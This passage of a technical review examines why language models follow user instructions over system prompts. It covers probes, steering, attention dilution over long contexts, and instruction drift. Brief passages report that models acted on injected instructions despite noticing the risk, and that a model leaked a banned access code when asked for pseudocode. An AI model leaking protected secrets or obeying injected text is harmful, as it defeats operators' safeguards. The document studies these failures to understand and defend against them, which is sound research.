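The effect of wording depended on the model. Claiming absolute authority in the system prompt raised compliance by 0.27 in gpt-oss-20b but had almost no effect in Llama-3.1-8B. Claiming in the user text that earlier instructions were cancelled reduced compliance to 0.02 or less in both Llama models, but caused no similar drop in the three models that follow the hierarchy.

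However, the control moves a rule from the user's message to the system message, which both changes the rule's role and puts the two rules in separate messages. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, varied these separately on 14 open-weight models, most with reasoning both on and off, for a total of 26 configurations. When a user's line and a saved note shared one message, the first won in 72% to 95% of replies that followed either. When they were in separate messages, the first won in only 23% to 63%.

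If a model ignores roles entirely but follows the first line 80% of the time within one message and 45% of the time across two, the control would give 0.45 − 0.80 = −0.35, which is more negative than any value in the table. The "against the hierarchy" regime could therefore result from the message boundary alone. The same effect may make the positive values too low.

A cleaner comparison by Laddha and colleagues suggests that the system role can make a rule less likely to win in some tasks. They sent an operator's rule first, with the same label in the text, in either the system message (the developer message for gpt-oss) or a separate user message. When the task was to choose a tool or a place to write a file, the rule won less often from the system message in all 26 configurations, by 6 to 49 points. This includes gpt-oss, even though the developer message wins most of its conflicts on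 those models when they act at all. The written label seems to give the rule much of the priority that the role should give it.

These results also limit what position can explain. Splitting two lines into separate messages hardly changes their places in the sequence, but it often changes which one the model follows. A signal that tracks only how early a token comes, like the Systemness reading in gpt-oss-20b, can't explain that change.

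### Can a probe read which side will win?

Balp-Straffon and colleagues trained probes to predict which instruction would win. On Llama-3.1-8B, the probes read the vector at the last token of the prompt, just before the reply, and the best one reached a balanced accuracy of 0.97. (Balanced accuracy gives both outcomes equal weight, so chance is 0.5.) As the researchers point out, success was to be expected, because a model that is about to produce one of the outcomes must contain some trace of it. A more useful baseline than chance is a classifier that uses only surface features, namely which conflict it is, how each side words its rule, and which of the two rules is in the system message. That classifier reached 0.80, 17 points below the probe. On Qwen2.5-7B the best probe reached 0.95, compared with 0.75 from surface features, and on gpt-oss-20b it reached 0.93, compared with 0.77. However,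 those two probes read tokens of the reply itself, after the model had begun to answer.

Even this baseline may be too weak, because it adds up a separate contribution for each feature and has no term for a particular conflict in a particular direction. Suppose a model always writes English rather than Spanish and plain text rather than JSON, a data format. In one direction, the benchmark puts English and JSON in the system message, so the system message wins the language conflict and loses the format conflict. In the other direction, it puts Spanish and plain text there, and the results are reversed. No single contribution for "direction" can predict the results of both conflicts, but a vector that recorded which rule was in the system message could, even if it contained nothing about rank. Some of the 17 points may come from this record of where the rules were placed.

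Balp-Straffon and colleagues also report that the probes for Qwen2.5-7B and gpt-oss-20b stayed accurate when trained and tested at the same position, and the positions they compare include the last token of the system prompt. The vector at that token can't contain anything about the user's instruction, which comes later. A probe that predicts which instruction wins from that vector must be relying on what the system prompt asked for and how the model usually treats such requests.

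The probes also transferred poorly between categories of conflict. When Balp-Straffon and colleagues trained on one category and tested on another, balanced accuracy averaged 0.50 on Qwen2.5-7B and 0.56 on gpt-oss-20b, compared with 0.68 and 0.65 when they trained and tested on the same category. If the network had one general direction for "the system wins", a probe trained on conflicts about tone should also work on conflicts about format. The evidence fits a collection of more specific signals better than a single general one.

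### Steering the outcome

Steering a model gives stronger evidence than probing it. Balp-Straffon and colleagues chose four conflicts: JSON or plain text, bullets or numbers, past or present tense, and starting with "Hello" or "Greetings". They trained a probe for each conflict on Llama-3.1-8B, averaged the four probe directions, and added a multiple of the average at layer 12 while the model generated its reply. They ran each conflict both ways, with 96 samples each way, for a total of 768 replies per setting. They excluded broken text because a program might count an endless loop as following one of the rules.

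This average direction raised compliance with the system from 13.2% to 53.0%, while the direction that best separated the outcomes reached only 15.6%. At a somewhat lower strength, the four individual directions gave between 11% and 26% compliance, while their average gave 39.5%.

Steering worked in both directions for the lists and for the opening word, with compliance above 65% in each case. The same added vector produced bullets when the system prompt specified bullets and numbers when it specified numbers, which a vector that merely favoured one format couldn't do. Later layers must have combined the vector with information about which rule was in the system prompt and which was in the user message, so Llama-3.1-8B still had that information even though it normally followed the user.

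That still doesn't prove that the network represents the system role. The system's rule always came first, so the vector might encode "follow the earlier instruction". Some chat templates don't allow the order to be swapped, but the same vector could be tested on two rules in one user message. If it favoured the first rule there too, it would be tracking order.

For the other two conflicts, steering worked in only one direction. It got the model to write plain text or the present tense when the system prompt specified them, but failed when the system prompt specified JSON or the past tense. Some of the apparent success with tense was a scoring error, because the program counted replies without past-tense verbs as present tense, including one steered reply in the future tense. The result covers only one model and four conflicts about form, so it provides little evidence about safety rules.

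### Conflicts of role and conflicts of social rank

Zeng had studied the same Llama model a year earlier, using 120,000 prompts. Some set the system's rule against the user's, and others used the social framings from *Control Illusion*, such as a majority against a minority of experts. Probes at the prompt's last token predicted whether the model would follow the higher-ranked source, the lower-ranked one or neither, with AUCs above 0.89. Their performance rose steeply up to about layer 10. The signal appeared earlier and was stronger for system–user conflicts than for social ones.

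Zeng inferred from near-zero cosines that system–user conflicts and social-rank conflicts occupy separate subspaces. The cosines were already weak evidence, and a finding by Balp-Straffon and colleagues weakens the inference further. Probes transferred poorly even between two kinds of system–user conflict, so a difference between role and social rank needs no special explanation. Zeng's two sets of prompts also differ in layout, since only the system–user conflicts have the rules in separate messages.

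In Zeng's analysis of what each instruction adds to the score of the first output token, the two instructions pushed in opposite directions in 16.42% of majority–minority conflicts, compared with 25.61% of system–user conflicts. Where they did, the system's contribution was the larger in 10.92% of cases, while the majority's was the larger in 71.74%. (Zeng's caption describes these last figures as shares of all prompts, but 71.74% can't be a share of all prompts when only 16.42% show any opposition.)

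Zeng takes the opposite signs as evidence that the model detects the conflict, and infers that it lacks a stable rule for resolving it in the system's favour. The lack of a stable rule is well supported for this model, but the claim about detection is doubtful, because two instructions can favour different tokens without any part of the network comparing them. In the Peru example, "French" would raise the score of "La" and "English" would lower it even if nothing in the network detected the conflict.

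Zeng also tried to give the system prompt the advantage that social authority has, by adding the difference between the average vectors for majority–minority and system–user conflicts. The replies changed, but not consistently towards the system's rule, and in one of the two test cases a random vector of the same length had a similar effect. The test used a single question about the capital of China with two conflicting word limits.

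### Misreading the source or failing to obey it

Ye and colleagues attribute the failure to the model misidentifying where text came from. Zeng describes a model that detects the conflict and follows the user anyway, as do Balp-Straffon and colleagues. These accounts are compatible because the studies measure different things. The role probes use an instruction's tokens to estimate its source, while the other probes use the last token before the reply to estimate what the model is about to do. If a network misidentified the user's instruction as the operator's and followed it for that reason, the last token would still show that it was about to follow the user. A balanced accuracy of 0.97 for the outcome is therefore consistent with the model misidentifying the source.

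The role readings are compatible with disobedience, because a network can contain information that has no effect on its output. *It's How You Ask* (2026) reports that a probe on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct could predict the gender of the name at the end of a message with an accuracy of 0.717, but the name had no effect on the replies. The tag's trace could likewise have no effect on the output.

The evidence that models obey the wrong instruction because they misread who is speaking is strongest when text from a web page or tool imitates another role. In those cases, the text's style overrides most of the role tag's effect on which role the model assigns to the text, and the assigned role predicts whether the model obeys. The evidence is weaker for ordinary conflicts, such as one instruction asking for French and another for English, where neither imitates another role. Nobody in these studies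 ran role probes on Llama-3.1-8B, the model that most often sides with the user, and the steering results suggest that it does represent which rule is which.

There is also direct evidence that models can recognise a problem and go ahead anyway. Gupta and Tembey cite work on agents by Jianshuo Dong and colleagues (2026), who examined 634 turns in which Qwen3-8B had encountered an injected instruction and a probe had detected it. In 47.0% of them, the model explicitly mentioned the risk and then failed to act defensively. Recognising a risk isn't the same as identifying a role, but these failures can't all come from misclassifying the instruction as legitimate. Comments on the conflict are harder to interpret. Gemma-3-27B remarked on the contradiction in 34.3% of replies, more than any other model in the 41-conflict study, although its template has no system tag. It could detect that two instructions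 clash without identifying who wrote either.

Both faults can occur in one model, and the AUC of 0.74 for the role ratio leaves room for that. Here is an invented set of 100 conflicts:

| Network's reading of the sources | User wins | System wins |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 45 | 5 |
| Correct | 25 | 25 |

A predictor that uses only whether the reading was wrong has an AUC of 0.74 on these conflicts. But in 25 of the 70 failures, the model read the conflict correctly and still followed the user. If a developer corrected every wrong reading, and those conflicts then failed at the same rate as the correctly read ones in the table, failures would fall from 70 to 50. Fixing the remaining 50 would require training on priority.

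## Why a fixed prompt loses influence as the context grows

A model that correctly identifies the operator's instruction and follows it in a short exchange can still follow it less reliably later on. The system prompt stays the same length while user messages, replies and tool results accumulate after it. Each attention head's weights must sum to one across all these tokens, so every new token takes some weight from the rest. How much influence the prompt loses depends on what the heads have learned and on whether later text already reflects the prompt's effects.

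### The arithmetic of dilution

Suppose a head at the latest position scores each of a system prompt's $P$ tokens $D$ points higher than each of the $N$ other tokens in the context. Weights are proportional to the exponential of the score, so one prompt token counts as much as $e^D$ other tokens. The prompt's attention share is:

$$\text{share} = \frac{P e^{D}}{P e^{D} + N}$$

For a prompt of 200 tokens, this gives:

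| Total tokens in context | Share if D = 0 | Share if D = 3 | D needed for a 50% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 10% | 69% | 2.2 |
| 20,000 | 1% | 17% | 4.6 |
| 200,000 | 0.1% | 2% | 6.9 |

When $D$ is 0, the share is just the prompt's fraction of the text. When $D$ is 3, each prompt token counts as about 20 others, which gives the prompt a majority at 2,000 tokens but not at 20,000. Solving the formula for $D$ shows what it takes to hold a share $s$:

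$$D = \ln\frac{N}{P} + \ln\frac{s}{1-s}$$

Each tenfold increase in the other text therefore requires another 2.3 points. Bansal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove the corresponding result for a single target token in *Let's (not) just put things in Context*. The token's lead over its competitors must grow with the logarithm of the context length to guarantee it a fixed weight in the worst case.

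The formula assumes that all prompt tokens get one score, all other tokens get another, and $D$ stays the same as the text grows. Real heads are less uniform. If a head scores recent text higher, $D$ falls with distance and the prompt's share shrinks faster than in the table. The number of close competitors matters more than the total length. Bansal and colleagues show that if $m$ tokens score within $\Delta$ points of the target, the target's weight is at most $1/(1 + m e^{-\Delta})$. Fifty tokens within one point of the target limit its weight to about 5%, whereas 20,000 tokens that score 15 points lower together get less than 1% of the weight.

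A sharp head can escape dilution at any practical length by giving a few tokens a very large lead. One token that leads 199,999 others by 15 points gets 94% of the weight. Trained heads seem to have the necessary range. Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, measured the gap between the highest and lowest score that each position gives in Pythia-160m, a small open research model. The median gap was about 2 points before training and 17 to 18 in layers 1 to 3 afterwards. (The lead over close competitors may be much smaller than the gap to the lowest-scoring token.)

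*Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition* (2026) estimates how many of the highest-weighted tokens a model needs to keep its prediction loss within 5% of normal. With 2,048 tokens of web text, the estimates were 57 for a Llama model, 78 for a Qwen model and 504 for a Gemma model, and they rose with context length. Useful attention is therefore concentrated on a fraction of the context, but the estimates don't show whether that fraction would include a system prompt's tokens.

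*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that if attention scores stay within fixed bounds, every token's weight must eventually fall in proportion to $1/n$ as the number of tokens $n$ grows. Standard models meet this condition because they rescale the vectors that attention reads and their weight matrices are fixed, so no head can stay focused on a few tokens at every context length. Lian (2026), in *Causal Optimal-Transport Attention*, adds that rotary position encodings, which rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, can't prevent this on their own. An encoding that lowers each token's score in proportion to its distance lets recent text keep its share of attention, but it reduces the share that early text receives. If the penalty is 0.01 points per token, a system prompt 1,000 tokens back loses 10 points.

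Bansal and colleagues tested for the effect in Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They put a one-line bug in a code repository and increased the surrounding code from 5 lines to 10,000 while leaving the bug unchanged. Accuracy fell sharply. Dilution would explain this, but a longer program also contains more lines that look like the bug, so the task may have become harder for other reasons.

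### Scaling attention with length

A designer can offset dilution by making $D$ grow with the context. Nakanishi (2025), in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, multiplies every score by $s \log n$, where $s$ is a number that each head learns. *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (2022) had already used a factor of $\log n$. A lead of $D$ then becomes $sD\ln n$, and the prompt's share becomes:

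$$\text{share} = \frac{P\,n^{sD}}{P\,n^{sD} + N}$$

If $sD$ is greater than 1, the share rises towards 100% as the context grows. If $sD$ is less than 1, the share still falls, but more slowly. When Nakanishi added the method to a pretrained model, $s$ started at about 0.168, which keeps the average multiplier at 1 over the training lengths. With that value and $D = 3$, the 200-token prompt gets 84%, 60% and 32% at the three lengths in the table, instead of 69%, 17% and 2%.

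Nakanishi tested Scalable-Softmax on a model with 162 million parameters and a training length of 1,024 tokens. In a preliminary run, the model learned a separate multiplier for each context size, and the multipliers closely followed a logarithm of that size. In the main test, the model had to recall a seven-digit number hidden in a long text. A model trained with Scalable-Softmax from the start recalled it with reasonable accuracy at about ten times the training length, where the standard model failed. Switching to Scalable-Softmax late in pretraining, or afterwards, gave only part of the benefit.

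Before this test, Nakanishi also changed a position-encoding setting by a factor of 50 without retraining. This made the standard model worse even on short texts, so it may account for part of the gap. *Bayesian Attention Mechanism* (2025) provides some independent support, since Scalable-Softmax helped with almost all the position encodings tested there.

Theorists disagree about the right factor. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*, derive $\log n$ from a simplified model. A smaller factor makes all the tokens' vectors collapse towards one direction, and a larger one stops information from passing between tokens. They use this result to justify the scaling in Qwen models and in YaRN, a method for extending a model's context. *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (2026) cites other theories that favour $\sqrt{\log n}$. Hayase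 and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, explain the disagreement by showing that the right factor depends on how many tokens score close to the maximum.

Length scaling widens every gap in scores, so it helps the operator's system prompt only in heads that already score the prompt highly. If the prompt's tokens score one point below the rest, scaling with $s = 0.168$ lowers their share of attention at 20,000 tokens from 0.37% to 0.19%.

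### Attention sinks

Trained heads often put a large share of their attention on the first token, whatever that token is. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that its share is sometimes 20% to 50%. A common explanation is that a head's attention weights must sum to one even when no token is relevant, so the weight goes to a token where it does little harm. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, argue that sinks keep a model from mixing the information in different tokens too much.

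Attention to a sink has little effect on the output. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that the first token's value vectors are much smaller than those of other tokens. The first position also receives information only from itself, so if every conversation opens with the same marker, the vectors there are the same every time and can't contain anything about the operator's instructions.

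The total attention a system prompt receives is a poor measure of its influence, because that total usually includes the opening marker. Suppose an attention head gives 40% of its attention to the marker and 1% to the operator's words. If the words' share falls to 0.1%, the total only falls from 41% to 40.1%, even though the operator's words have lost nine-tenths of their attention.

Xiang found that attention to the prompt in Pythia-160m predicted how fast the prompt's influence faded, but only around training steps 512 to 1,000. Before then, attention weights missed information that reached later positions indirectly. Later, the first token and delimiters inside the prompt received most of the attention but carried no information specific to that prompt.

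A strong sink also makes the prompt's share of attention small from the start, but that share then falls much more slowly as the context grows. A sink that scores 12 points above ordinary tokens adds as much to the softmax denominator as about 163,000 of them. With the sink included, the 200-token prompt with $D = 3$ gets 2.4% of the attention at 2,000 tokens, 2.2% at 20,000 and 1.1% at 200,000.

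### Comparing two prompts under the same text

Xiang therefore measured the prompt's effect on the residual stream directly. The method takes two prompts, $x$ and $x'$, and adds the same human-written continuation $c$ to each. The model processes both sequences, and Xiang subtracts one residual stream from the other at the $t$-th token of the continuation, after layer $l$:

$$\delta_l(t) = \lVert h_l(x' \circ c,\, t) - h_l(x \circ c,\, t) \rVert$$

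The small circle means $c$ follows the prompt. Because the two continuations are identical, any difference must come from the prompts. If the model had written its own continuations, they would have diverged, and the difference could have come from the new text.

The main experiment used four kinds of prompt pairs, with 100 pairs of each: sentences that differ in one word, paraphrases, English sentences with their French translations, and unrelated sentences. Each pair had eight continuations from Wikipedia articles. Xiang averaged the difference over continuations and over windows of 16 tokens, scaled it by the normal variation between texts, and fitted a curve proportional to $t^{-\alpha}$. If $\alpha$ is 1, a tenfold increase in distance reduces the difference to a tenth, as dilution does when $D$ is 0. If $\alpha$ is 0.6, about a quarter remains, and if it is 0.35, about 45% remains.

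| Model | First layer, untrained | First layer, trained | Last layer measured, untrained | Last layer measured, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160m | 0.73 | 0.97 | 0.36 | 0.66 |
| Pythia-1b | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.18 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | not tested | 0.95 | not tested | 0.55 |

Training made the difference between prompts fade faster. Beyond the first layers, the exponents were about 0.55 to 0.7 in trained models and 0.2 to 0.5 in untrained ones. In Pythia-160m, the faster fading began between steps 128 and 512, after roughly 0.3 to 1 billion training tokens and before attention sinks appeared. The size of the initial difference had little effect on the rate. In the last measured layer of the trained model, the exponent was 0.70 for unrelated sentences and 0.69 for sentences that differed in one word.

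The content of the later text also mattered. When Xiang shuffled the sentences of the continuations, the exponents in untrained Pythia-160m stayed the same, but those in the deeper layers of trained Pythia-1b fell by 0.09 to 0.18. Coherent text may displace the prompt by giving these layers more relevant recent material, though Xiang did not test this. Later text would then compete with the prompt through its content as well as its number of tokens.

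These rates may not apply to system prompts in chat products. Xiang, an independent researcher, measured them in base models with at most 1.5 billion parameters and no chat training. The prompts were mostly single sentences, averaging about 26 tokens, and the continuations were unrelated to them. An operator's instruction, by contrast, remains relevant throughout a conversation, and chat training encourages a model to keep retrieving it.

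The decay also slowed at later positions in the trained Qwen models. Xiang measured them up to 2,048 tokens, and in Qwen2.5-0.5B the exponent fell to 0.23 to 0.57 between the last two windows, depending on the layer. Further tests ruled out estimation bias, a sink specific to one prompt, and the long-range structure of the text. In the first layer, attention to the prompt oscillated by about 30% around a $1/t$ curve, which suggests an effect of the position encoding, but Xiang did not establish the cause. The slowdown makes it risky to extrapolate to longer contexts, because from 1,000 to 100,000 tokens an exponent of 0.6 leaves 6% of the difference, while an exponent of 0.3 leaves 25%.

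### Direct reading and relay

A prompt can influence a late position in two ways. A head at that position can attend to the prompt itself, which Xiang calls the direct path. Or it can attend to a later token whose vector already contains information about the prompt, which Xiang calls relay. Xiang's mathematical bound accounts for both. For the $i$-th token after the prompt:

$$\delta_l(i) \le a\,\delta_{l-1}(i) + b\,\bar{\delta}_{l-1}(i) + g\,\frac{P}{i}$$

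The bar means the average over the first $i$ tokens of the continuation, and the constants $a$, $b$ and $g$ depend on the model's weights. The first term is the difference already present at that position, the second is relay, and the third is the direct path, which shrinks through dilution.

Before the first layer, the continuation's vectors are the same in both runs, so only the direct term contributes and the difference after that layer is at most of order $P/i$. In the second layer, relay averages $P/1, P/2, \dots, P/i$. These add up to about $P\ln i$, so their average is about $P\ln i/i$. Each further layer can contribute one more logarithm, so after $L$ layers and $t$ tokens the bound is of order:

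$$\frac{P(\log t)^{L-1}}{t}$$

The proof requires that scores are bounded and that residual vectors don't come too close to zero before rescaling. Scores are bounded in the standard designs the proof covers, and Xiang checked the condition on residual vectors for the texts used. Xiang also solved the equations exactly for a simplified model in which every head attends uniformly and found the same logarithms, so they aren't an artefact of the proof.

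The bound is informative only when $t$ is much larger than $P e^{\Delta}$, where $\Delta$ is the gap between a head's highest and lowest scores. For a 26-token prompt and the 17-point gap in the early layers of trained Pythia-160m, $P e^{\Delta}$ is over 600 million tokens, so the bound is uninformative at the lengths Xiang measured. The measured exponents of 0.55 to 0.7 therefore neither confirm nor contradict the theorem.

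Relay can't recover information that no intermediate token has encoded. Bansal and colleagues prove that, in a single attention layer, a generated token can carry a signal from an earlier token only in proportion to its attention weight on that token. The best relays are therefore tokens generated soon after the prompt, when the prompt still received a large share of attention.

Xiang separated the two paths in Pythia-160m by splitting each head's output into what it read from the prompt and what it read from later tokens (relay). Before training, relay accounted for 73% to 97% of the squared difference at late positions in layers 2 to 11. It faded slowly, with exponents between 0.01 and 0.18, which explains why untrained models retain the difference for so long. By step 512, relay faded faster in these layers, with exponents between 0.38 and 0.52.

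Xiang concludes that training suppresses relay, but the fully trained model is harder to interpret. Relay still accounted for about half of the late difference in its deeper layers. The exponent there was around 0.2 for relay, 0.4 for the direct path and 0.6 for their sum. The sum can fade faster than either part because the two partly cancel. For example, if the direct path's contribution falls from 10 to 4 and relay's shrinks from −5 to −3, the sum falls from 5 to 1. That is a drop of 80%, compared with 60% for the direct path and 40% for relay. Xiang accepts that only the sum is reliable in this case.

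### Over-squashing

Over-squashing is a loss of sensitivity to individual tokens as information from a long input converges on the final vector. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024) derives an upper bound on how much a change in one input token can alter that vector. The bound adds up the contributions of every route through the layers from that token to the last position. Each route contributes the product of the attention weights along it, with an allowance for the residual stream, which lets information stay at the same position.

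Early tokens have far more routes to the last position than late ones. In a three-layer model with five tokens, the first token has 15 routes and the last has only one. Barbero and colleagues use this difference to explain the results of a copying test on Google's Gemini 1.5. When the model had to report the last digit of a row of ones ending in a zero, it started to answer "one" at a length of about 300. It did considerably better when the zero came first and it had to report the first digit.

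Counting routes therefore predicts, if anything, that a system prompt at the start will have more influence than recent user text. But more routes don't guarantee more influence, because dilution lowers the weights along them. In Xiang's uniform-attention model, the extra routes contribute the logarithms, yet the prompt's total influence still shrinks. Barbero and colleagues attribute the strong influence of the latest tokens to a preference for recent text that models learn in training. Their analysis treats attention weights as independent of the input, so it can't predict which of two conflicting instructions a model will follow.

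### Cancelling the dilution

Xiang next tested whether the prompt's effect would last if its attention share stopped falling. The experiment added $\log\frac{q+1}{P}$ to the scores that each later position $q$ gives to the prompt's tokens, except the first. This makes $D$ grow with the context. If the head otherwise scores all tokens equally, the prompt's share stays at about half. A second version fitted the strength of this bias separately for each head, so that its attention to a typical prompt token would stop falling. Here are the exponents for layer 11 of Pythia-160m:

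| Training step | No bias | Same bias in every head | Bias fitted to each head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| 512 | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| 143,000 (fully trained) | 0.65 | 0.25 | −0.01 |

The fitted bias nearly stopped the fading at steps 0 and 512. In the fully trained model, it overcorrected. The exponents were between −0.12 and −0.01 across the measured layers, so the difference between prompts grew slightly with distance.

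The experiment shows that the prompt's influence depends on its share of attention, but that share can fall either because there are more tokens or because heads come to attend more to recent ones. In the first layer of Pythia-160m, the exponent rose from 0.72 at step 1,000 to 0.96 at step 4,000 as the layer came to attend more to recent text. The bias used in the experiment counteracts both causes and can't separate them, so the result doesn't establish Xiang's inference that the fading requires dilution.

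The bias also made the model worse at predicting text. Perplexity, which is higher when a model gives the actual next tokens lower probability, rose by 16.1% with a uniform bias across all heads and by at least 140% with the fitted biases. At half strength, the uniform bias raised perplexity by 2.6% and reduced the exponent in layer 11 from 0.65 to 0.48. As a control, Xiang applied the half-strength bias to a stretch of the same length at the start of the continuation. The exponent then fell only to 0.63, so the effect came mainly from attention to the prompt rather than from general disturbance to the model.

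Xiang also tried the bias on two small chat models with a system prompt telling them to answer only in French. At half strength, the share of 2,048-token outputs entirely in French rose from 31% to 94% in Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. In the 1.5B version, it rose from 84% to between 94% and 100%, depending on the strength. However, the share of the 1.5B model's outputs that discussed the instruction in their second half also rose, from 19% to between 56% and 69%, partly because the test forced the model to keep writing after its story had ended.

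A constant bias of the same average strength worked just as well for the 1.5B model, with less echoing. The benefit therefore came from giving the instruction more attention overall, and the bias didn't need to grow with length. In eight-turn conversations with a user who wrote in English, the 1.5B model stayed in French throughout 78% of conversations without a bias and 84% to 91% with one. This is only a trend, because there were just 32 conversations per condition.

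Mu and colleagues, by contrast, saw little improvement from extra attention to the system message. Extra attention may not help a model find which of many rules applies. Xiang's prompt had only one rule, and it applied to every sentence.

### Influence through text already written

A prompt's influence can also persist through the text it has already shaped. Once a reply has begun in French, it is likely to continue in French even if no attention head still attends to the instruction to use French.

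Xiang tested this by letting models continue freely from pairs of prompts and training a classifier on the words they produced. After 512 tokens, the classifier identified the prompt's language with 81% accuracy for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 84% for Pythia-160m (chance was 50%), but it could no longer detect a changed detail, a paraphrase or a change of genre. When both prompts were followed by the same continuation, however, the difference due to language faded about as fast as the difference due to one changed word. Language therefore seems to have persisted through the generated text rather than through a lasting effect of the prompt itself. Even so, 4 to 11 of every 32 Qwen continuations switched language, and the test covered only three scenes.

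The same mechanism can work against the operator. If a user gets the model to reply in English once, that reply stays in the context and makes further English more likely.

For this reason, some rules are probably more vulnerable to dilution than others, though Xiang's experiments didn't compare them. A rule about language, tone or format affects every reply, so each reply helps maintain it. A rule against giving medical dosages may leave no trace in the conversation until someone asks for a dosage 50,000 tokens later. The model then has to retrieve the rule from the system prompt, unless training has also put it in the weights.

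## How well instructions hold in long conversations

A falling attention share matters to an operator only if the model also follows the system prompt less closely. Instruction drift is the observed decline in how closely a model follows its system prompt over a conversation, whatever the cause. *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reported the first careful measurement of it.

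In one experiment, two copies of a chatbot talked to each other for eight rounds, each with its own system prompt. One copy played the user, and the other was the agent under test. Afterwards, the agent was returned to each round in turn and given a fixed probe question in place of the user's message. A short program scored each answer from 0 to 1. For an agent with the prompt "Always reply in French", the probe was "What do you do in London as a tourist?", and the score was a language detector's confidence that the answer was in French.

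The benchmark has 100 system prompts in five categories: multiple-choice answers, characters, answer formats, facts to remember, and languages. Across 200 conversations with random pairs of prompts, LLaMA2-chat-70B gradually stopped following its system prompt. GPT-3.5 Turbo followed its prompt better, but its score still fell by 10%.

The agent also began to follow the other chatbot's instruction. For example, if the copy playing the user had a prompt to respond with lots of joy, the agent would tend to sound more joyful too. The agent saw only the other chatbot's messages, not its prompt, so it was imitating text rather than obeying a competing command. Fading attention to the system prompt could explain why a model stops speaking French, but not why it starts to imitate the other chatbot's tone.

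Li and colleagues also ran the test with an empty system prompt for the copy of the model playing the user, and concluded from the result that this copy's instructions did not contribute to the drift. However, the copy presumably still wrote in English, which already works against a rule such as "Always reply in French".

### Attention that falls in steps

To look for a cause, Li and colleagues tracked the share of attention on the system prompt in a smaller model, LLaMA2-7B. They report results for one attention head across 12 conversations. The share stayed almost flat while the agent wrote a reply, then dropped sharply between replies.

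Simple dilution predicts a different curve. If a head gives every token the same weight, a 100-token prompt has a 20% share when the context is 500 tokens long. A 200-token reply lowers that to 14%, and a 200-token user message lowers it further to 11%. The reply should lower the prompt's share more than the user message does. In the measured head, the reply barely lowered it, so the gap between the prompt tokens' scores and the other tokens' scores must have changed from turn to turn.

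Li and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. Attention outputs are weighted averages, so if the prompt's vectors all point in similar directions, and the attention head's matrices preserve this, the text the model generates will stay within nearly the same narrow cone of directions. A user's text can come from outside the cone and widen it. The proof leaves out the feed-forward networks and the rescaling, and it describes which vectors are possible, not how much attention they get. One result is that random user tokens are almost certain to widen the cone to the whole space after about 33,000 tokens in LLaMA 2 70B, but that model's context holds only 4,096.

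The drift and attention measurements also come from models of different sizes. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the measurements show only that drift and changes in attention occur together.

### Split-softmax and repetition

If lost attention causes drift, restoring it should help. Li and colleagues tested this with split-softmax, which changes the weights in every head without any retraining. If $\pi$ is the system prompt's attention share and $k$ is a number between 0 and 1, the method raises the share to $\pi^k$ and scales the other weights down to fit:

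$$\alpha'_j = \frac{\pi^k}{\pi}\,\alpha_j \ \text{ for prompt tokens}, \qquad \alpha'_j = \frac{1-\pi^k}{1-\pi}\,\alpha_j \ \text{ for all others}$$

When $k$ is 0.5, a share of 16% becomes 40%, and a share of 1% becomes 10%.

An experiment on LLaMA2-chat-70B compared split-softmax with classifier-free guidance and with repeating the system prompt before the user's messages. All three methods can damage a model's other abilities, so the experiment compared them at equal drops in score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. For a given drop, split-softmax overall kept the agent at least as close to its prompt as repetition did, without using up context. It did better than repetition early in the conversation and worse late in it. Guidance worked very well in the first round but not in later ones. The experiment used only five system prompts, in 20 pairings.

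Split-softmax slows the fall in attention to the system prompt but doesn't stop it. For example, a drop from 16% to 1% becomes a drop from 40% to 10%. Repeating the prompt before every user message probably works for longer because it adds copies about as fast as the conversation grows. The prompt's fraction of the text therefore hardly changes, and there is always a copy near the reply.

Attention sinks may be one reason Mu and colleagues saw little benefit from split-softmax. The method keeps the ratios of attention within the prompt fixed. If the prompt includes an opening marker with 40% of the attention and the operator's words have 1%, setting $k$ to 0.5 raises their share only to about 1.6%. If the marker didn't count as part of the prompt, their share would rise to 10%.

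### Harmless turns between conflicting instructions

More recent models still drift. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (Kariyappa and Suh, 2026) tested the reasoning models Gemma-4-31B, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on conflicts from the IHEval benchmark. Each conversation began with the system's rule and ended with the user's conflicting request, with zero, four or eight harmless exchanges in between. Each length was tested with 541 conflicts over form, such as capitals or word counts, and 1,860 over safety, such as keeping an access code secret.

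Failures generally increased with the number of exchanges, especially for rules about form. Kariyappa and Suh then had a language model read the reasoning behind each failure and find the first step that went wrong:

- **Identification:** the reasoning omits or misstates a relevant instruction.
- **Resolution:** the reasoning includes the relevant instructions but gives priority to the wrong one.
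- **Realization:** the reasoning reaches the right decision, but the reply violates it.

On rules about form, Qwen failed mostly at resolution when no exchanges were inserted. As the conversation grew, it increasingly failed to identify the relevant instructions at all. Gemma shifted the same way but failed less often. On safety conflicts, Gemma remained highly compliant at every length, while Qwen's failures were mostly failures of resolution. Claude's failures rose modestly and were mostly failures of realization. In one realization failure, the system prompt banned any mention of an access code, and the user asked for the instructions as pseudocode. The model noted the ban in its reasoning and then wrote pseudocode that contained the access code.

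Written reasoning is an imperfect record of what a network computes, as Kariyappa and Suh point out, so a rule missing from it may still have had some influence.

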